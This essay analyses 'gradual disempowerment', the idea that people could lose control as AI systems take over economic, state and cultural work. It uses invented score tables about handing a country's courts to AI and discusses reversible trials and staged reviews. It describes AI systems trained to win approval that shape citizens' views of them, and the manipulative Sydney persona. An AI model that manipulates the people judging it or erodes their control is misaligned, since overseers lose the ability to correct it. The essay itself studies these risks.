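People can give up Facebook, but if AI systems come to do most of a society's work, nobody may be able to do without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control in this way without a vote, a coup or any AI system seeking power.

### How people could lose control without anyone taking it

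Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government that lets its population starve loses its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people matters more than elections or consumer choice, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

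In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have reason to supply it. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less influence as customers. Sharma and colleagues think people will probably compete at first with teams of humans and AI assistants. Later, firms that insist on human oversight may lose out to firms that don't. Human work can decline even before AI is able to replace it, because a student who expects AI to take over accounting won't train as an accountant.

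Governments may also need their citizens less. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this leaves them freer to ignore what their people want. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, but a government that automated its security forces would remove that check. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and explained them to politicians.

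Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and values as well as art. They think of ideas as competing to spread. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their community. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, harmful ideas may last longer. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the character entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt it after a few lines of prompting.

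Culture also shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Culture is especially important for judging a handover because citizens who lose their economic influence can still object, but a change in culture can alter what they object to. By year twelve in the invented country, people would have learned what courts are for partly from AI systems.

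Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose wages collapse and the government pays everyone an income by taxing AI companies. Citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also restricts AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read just as they are losing influence over its decisions. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

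### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that everyone would lose power. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need AI systems that don't do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI systems earn no wages, the post argues, all the income goes to the human owners of capital, and governments can tax any wages that AI systems do earn. The critic also asks how the people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them.

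Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that a title can outlast the power behind it. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say over the money. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of a smooth decline, but it still shows that a title can survive without power. For most citizens, the difference between control by AI systems and control by a few hundred owners may matter less than it seems, because they would lose the ability to revise the arrangement either way.

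Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedbacks that make matters worse but none that restrain them, and that the public in it only watches. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out because of it, with different results in the United States, Europe and China. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it. Jedlička seems right that the handover is unlikely to go smoothly. Conflict would also leave later citizens a public record of what people objected to.

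Elections are another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, doubts that such powers are enough. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he predicted that every politician would promise to protect human jobs and human oversight, but that competition would prevent any of them from delivering. Voters would keep changing governments without getting the policy they wanted.

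The critic also thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and fix it. This is a good reason for optimism if people continue to see it as a problem. To make the strongest opposing case, the critic describes how they might stop seeing it that way. Companies and states gain by using AI systems that only partly do what people want, and people adopt beliefs that justify their own conduct. If an AI system wants to spend resources on making paperclips, people ask who they are to judge. They also come to prefer AI systems that play down what people are losing. The critic found this story more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because radical cultural change has often depended on an older generation dying, and people in that future may live much longer.

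The two sides also disagree about how well wealth protects people. The critic argues that people rich enough to buy culture will decide which culture succeeds. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what consumers want. Another reader compared this to eighteenth-century France, where aristocrats read Voltaire because few writers on their own side were as witty, and some were sincerely persuaded to give up power. The reader hopes that AI writers would persuade people to give up control only if that were right, because defenders of human control could afford equally engaging work. The aristocrats who changed their minds could have come to understand more, even though they lost power as a result.

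### A handover that people choose and can undo

The critic thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse control to AI systems that are more competent and better motivated than people. Even someone who agrees has to ask how to hand over control. Suppose the invented country votes to give its courts to AI systems for five years. Before the vote, it publishes the neighbouring country's error rates. It keeps the skills of enough human judges up to date that they could run the courts, and the old system returns after the five years unless voters renew the new one.

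From the before-the-change standpoint, voters use their current values to compare this trial with the present courts. Their scores of 60 and 40 were for an irreversible thirty-year handover that included the budget and lawmaking. They might score a five-year trial in the courts at 62, because they would get faster verdicts and could still end the trial. If they scored it at 55, this standpoint would support their refusal.

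The after-the-change standpoint also works fairly well here. At the first review, in year five, people have used both kinds of court but their values have not yet shifted. Their approval is meaningful evidence because they could have ended the trial. By the third review, in year fifteen, approval is weaker evidence.

An idealized observer would not need a trial period herself. But like Railton's Lonnie-Plus, she could advise people who know less than she does to try the courts before committing themselves. Her advice about making the courts permanent would still depend on the values she started from.

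From the cross-generational standpoint, the trial is acceptable as long as people born after the vote can end it when they grow up. A renewal date in the law does not guarantee that they can. If the courts need 5,000 judges and only 200 are still practicing by year fifteen, citizens who vote against renewal will have too few judges to run the courts without AI.

### A drift driven by competition

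Now suppose that nobody votes. The country and a neighbour each have officials who review the decisions of AI systems, which slows the economy. The invented scores below show how the country's people rate each outcome by their present values. The neighbour's people see their own choice in the same way.

| Invented scores for the country | Neighbour keeps human review | Neighbour drops it |
|---|---|---|
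| Country keeps human review | 60 | 30 |
| Country drops it | 70 | 45 |

Dropping review scores higher whether the neighbour keeps review (70 against 60) or drops it (45 against 30). If both governments reason this way, both countries end up at 45, although they could have had 60 by agreeing to keep review. Nobody's values have changed, and each government has followed its people's wishes. From the before-the-change standpoint, the drift is therefore a change for the worse, judged by the same scores that led to it. The critic is hopeful about such agreements because only a few states and companies lead in AI. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried, because countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't.

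People might approve of the handover after ten years and regret it after fifty. Duvenaud expects the early years to look good to the average person, with cheaper goods, better services and perhaps a luxury apartment. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Governments might then see a family living on an acre of land as selfishly wasting resources that could support millions of digital minds.

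An idealized observer would see that both countries could have had 60, so she would reject the way the change came about, but she might still think AI-run courts were better. Wiblin raised a similar point when he asked Duvenaud whether a future run by machines could be good even if no human endorsed it. Duvenaud, who thinks what is valuable depends on what people care about, replied that such a future would be a strange accident, and that if it were wonderful, people who had kept control could choose to create it. His reply gives even someone who believes in objective value a reason to keep control, because people who keep control can hand it over later. But waiting has drawbacks, and people in control might never make the better choice.

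The cross-generational standpoint also rejects this drift, mainly because later people may be unable to reverse it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to power grids, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm. AI could become as deeply embedded in markets and essential infrastructure, and a country that removed it from its armed forces would endanger its own security.

### AI systems that shape the people who judge them

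In a third case, the AI systems that run the courts also write most of the news about the courts, teach civics in schools and answer citizens' questions about the law. The systems' developers have trained them to win approval, and by year twelve 95 percent of citizens approve of the courts.

Judged by the values people hold when they vote on the handover, changing those values is unacceptable unless people asked for the change. A voter might want an AI tutor to make her more patient with complicated evidence, but that doesn't mean she has asked AI-run courts to make her fond of them.

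The after-the-change standpoint gives its approval, but for the same reason that Bob approved of conspiracy theories once his recommender system had converted him. In the earlier calculation, approval raised the chance of a good handover only from 50 percent to about 53. If AI systems can win approval for 95 percent of handovers, good or bad, the chance after hearing of approval is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.50

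Voters learn nothing from it, so even this standpoint gives them no reason to go ahead, unless they believe that approval makes a handover good regardless of how people came to approve.

An idealized observer would ask whether citizens would still approve of the handover if they knew how they had come to approve of it. People usually stay grateful to a good teacher after learning how the teacher influenced them, but they may lose a taste for flattery once they learn how they acquired it. The test is hard to apply to a handover because citizens would have to get the missing facts from the AI systems themselves.

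When we compare generations, they simply disagree, since the young approve of the handover and their grandparents did not. But Jefferson's concern for the freedom of successors still applies. The young can vote, but they have no independent source from which to form a different opinion, so they are less free than people who live under a bad law and know that it is bad.

| Standpoint | Chosen and reversible | Drift driven by competition | AI systems shape the judges |
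|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Accepts it if the trial beats the present courts by current values | Rejects it, because people would rather both countries kept review | Rejects it, unless people asked to be changed in this way |
| After the change | Accepts it if people renew it while free to refuse | May approve in the comfortable years and regret it later | Approves, but the approval is no evidence |
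| Idealized observer | Can recommend a trial, but observers may differ on permanence | Rejects the route, though perhaps not AI-run courts | Rejects it, unless approval survives knowing its cause |
| Cross-generational | Accepts it while successors can end it | Rejects it if successors have no way out | Rejects it, because successors cannot form an independent view |

All four standpoints can accept the reversible trial, but this agreement covers how control should be handed over and leaves open how much AI systems should finally decide. Two citizens could both vote for the trial while one hopes it succeeds and the other hopes it fails. In the other two cases, support comes mainly from people's contentment afterwards, which is least reliable when they have no alternative or when the AI systems produced that contentment.

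### Why small steps matter

Even a country that votes at every stage can end up with an arrangement its people would have rejected at the start. Suppose that human judges decide every case at stage 0, AI systems draft verdicts for human judges to sign at stage 1, and AI systems decide alone at stage 2. Suppose also that living at each stage changes what people value.

| Invented scores | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
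|---|---|---|---|
| People at stage 0 | 50 | 52 | 40 |
| People at stage 1 | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| People at stage 2 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

If a government offers people at stage 0 a direct move to stage 2, they refuse, because they prefer what they have by 50 to 40. If it offers stage 1, they accept by 52 to 50. Some years later, people at stage 1 accept stage 2 by 55 to 52. People at stage 2 then prefer it to both earlier arrangements. Each vote reflected the voters' values at the time, yet the outcome depended on the order of the offers. Whoever decides what goes on the ballot therefore has great power, and so does a company whose product makes stage 1 cheap. A country may also drift through the same steps without a vote.

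The later people may have learned better, so the change in values does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked on a closely related problem. In a 2001 lecture, *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen*, he asked whether economists can still speak of progress when the preferences they use to measure it change along with the economy.

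Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, considers sequences of improvements, in which people prefer each new situation to the last by the preferences they have at the time. Such a sequence could go in a circle. A family in the country might miss the shops and move to town, then miss the quiet and move back. Each move was an improvement, but nobody could say that the family had made progress. The paper gives two theorems for cases where preferences are adaptive, which roughly means that people tend to favour what they are used to.

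1. If preferences are adaptive, sequences of improvements never circle.
2. If sequences never circle, a single function V can rank the situations. V(y) is greater than V(x) when a sequence of improvements leads from x to y.

He also shows the converse, so economists can use this ranking only if preferences are adaptive. The theorems assume that preferences are continuous, that people always want more of something, and that a further regularity condition holds.

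The three-stage table fits the pattern. People who move to stage 1 still prefer it to stage 0, by 52 to 45, and those who move on to stage 2 still prefer it to stage 1, by 60 to 50. The sequence never reverses, so V ranks stage 2 above stage 1 and stage 1 above stage 0. By this measure the full handover is progress, even though people at stage 1 rank it last.

The ranking is consistent, which is hard to achieve when values keep changing, but it gives people at stage 0 no reason to want stage 2. The ranking is possible because people grow attached to what they have, and that attachment also makes their later approval weak evidence. If people at stage 2 had scored stage 0 at 65, they would have gone back to it, and the sequence would have formed a loop with no ranking. Von Weizsäcker was also writing about consumption, and a change in who governs may not work like a change in what people buy.

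Von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) argues that institutions cannot be stable or legitimate unless people's preferences adapt to the arrangements they live under. If people tired of every arrangement as soon as they had it, they could never keep any court system. The voters' attachment to human judges presumably also comes partly from habit, so habit alone is no reason to discount the later citizens' views.

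### What opinion polls can contribute

Polls taken now record the earlier values, or at least the values of people who have not yet handed over much. Jedlička cites surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2025 and YouGov in 2026 as evidence that the public has mixed views on AI and jobs, trust and governance. These general attitudes are a poor guide to how people would vote on the courts. Someone may distrust AI companies and still want an AI system to clear the backlog of appeals, or enjoy using a chatbot and still want a human judge.

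Researchers would learn more by asking the same people about a trial they could end, a permanent transfer and each intermediate stage. In the three-stage country, a poll about stage 1 alone would find support, which a government could mistake for support for the whole plan. Many respondents also use AI systems already, so the change they are judging may already have influenced their answers. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording how much each person uses AI and questioning the same people again over several years.

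### Procedures that use several standpoints

A country can design a procedure without first settling which standpoint is correct. It could transfer control in stages, with a review every five years, and require each new stage to pass two tests. First, people must prefer the new stage to the present one by their current values. Second, the new stage must have scored higher than the starting arrangement when people rated both at the outset. Stage 1 passes both tests. Stage 2 passes the first, by 55 to 52, but fails the second, because people at stage 0 scored it at 40 and their own arrangement at 50.

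The country would therefore stop at stage 1. Carroll and colleagues' every-function rule gives the same result if staying at stage 0 counts as doing nothing, since all three groups prefer stage 1 to stage 0. If the first people's objections were sound, this is a better outcome than the step-by-step votes produced. But if their scores count forever, the procedure locks in their values.

One remedy is to give the earlier scores less weight over time. Suppose a review averages the scores of people at stage 0 and stage 1, with weight w on the earlier group. Stage 1 scores 52 whatever the weight. Stage 2 scores 40w + 55(1 − w), or 55 − 15w, which is more than 52 only when w is below 0.2. If w starts at 1 and falls evenly to zero over twenty years, the earlier group can block stage 2 for sixteen years but not permanently. The length of the delay is a political choice, and the calculation assumes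 that the two groups' scores share a scale.

Later reviewers would learn very little from scores alone, so people should also record their reasons. A voter might write that a person who loses a case should hear why from someone who could have decided differently. Reviewers in year fifteen could then say whether the AI-run courts satisfy that concern, whether it rested on a mistake, or whether people have stopped sharing it. Only the last would be a change in values that nobody had argued for.

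The country also needs people who know what the earlier arrangement was like. It could send one in twenty cases, chosen by lot, to human judges. Judges would stay in practice, jurors born after the vote would see a human trial, and researchers could compare delays and wrongful convictions in similar cases. Defendants sent to the slower courts could fairly complain. The country could let them transfer, but the comparison would then be less reliable. Jurors would also bring the values of their own time. A thirty-year-old in year twenty-five could know both kinds of court, as Mill's competent judge must, without ever having cared about public participation as her grandmother did.

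Reviewers should look at more than satisfaction, because polls could show people growing happier while they lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how complex legislation has become and how much popular content AI systems produce. These measures could reveal a loss of influence, but not whether the loss was worth it.

Von Weizsäcker, in *Induced Preferences*, connects adaptive preferences with Karl Popper's idea of piecemeal engineering, in which a society reforms its institutions bit by bit and learns from experience. The three-stage table suggests that such a society should compare each step with its starting point as well as with the step before. These reviews cannot remove the pressure of competition. Two countries that both want to keep human oversight need an agreement, because a country that pauses alone for five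 years may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI influence to be only stopgaps, because each limit means giving up some benefit, which gives people a reason to get around it.

All these procedures are easiest to set up before the transfer begins. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, argues for acting early because governments may lose the incentive to pass such taxes once they no longer depend on their citizens' work. Voters may lose interest too. People at stage 2 score stage 0 at 30, so they have little reason to pay for spare judges and a way back. The money for both would have to be set aside while people still want them.
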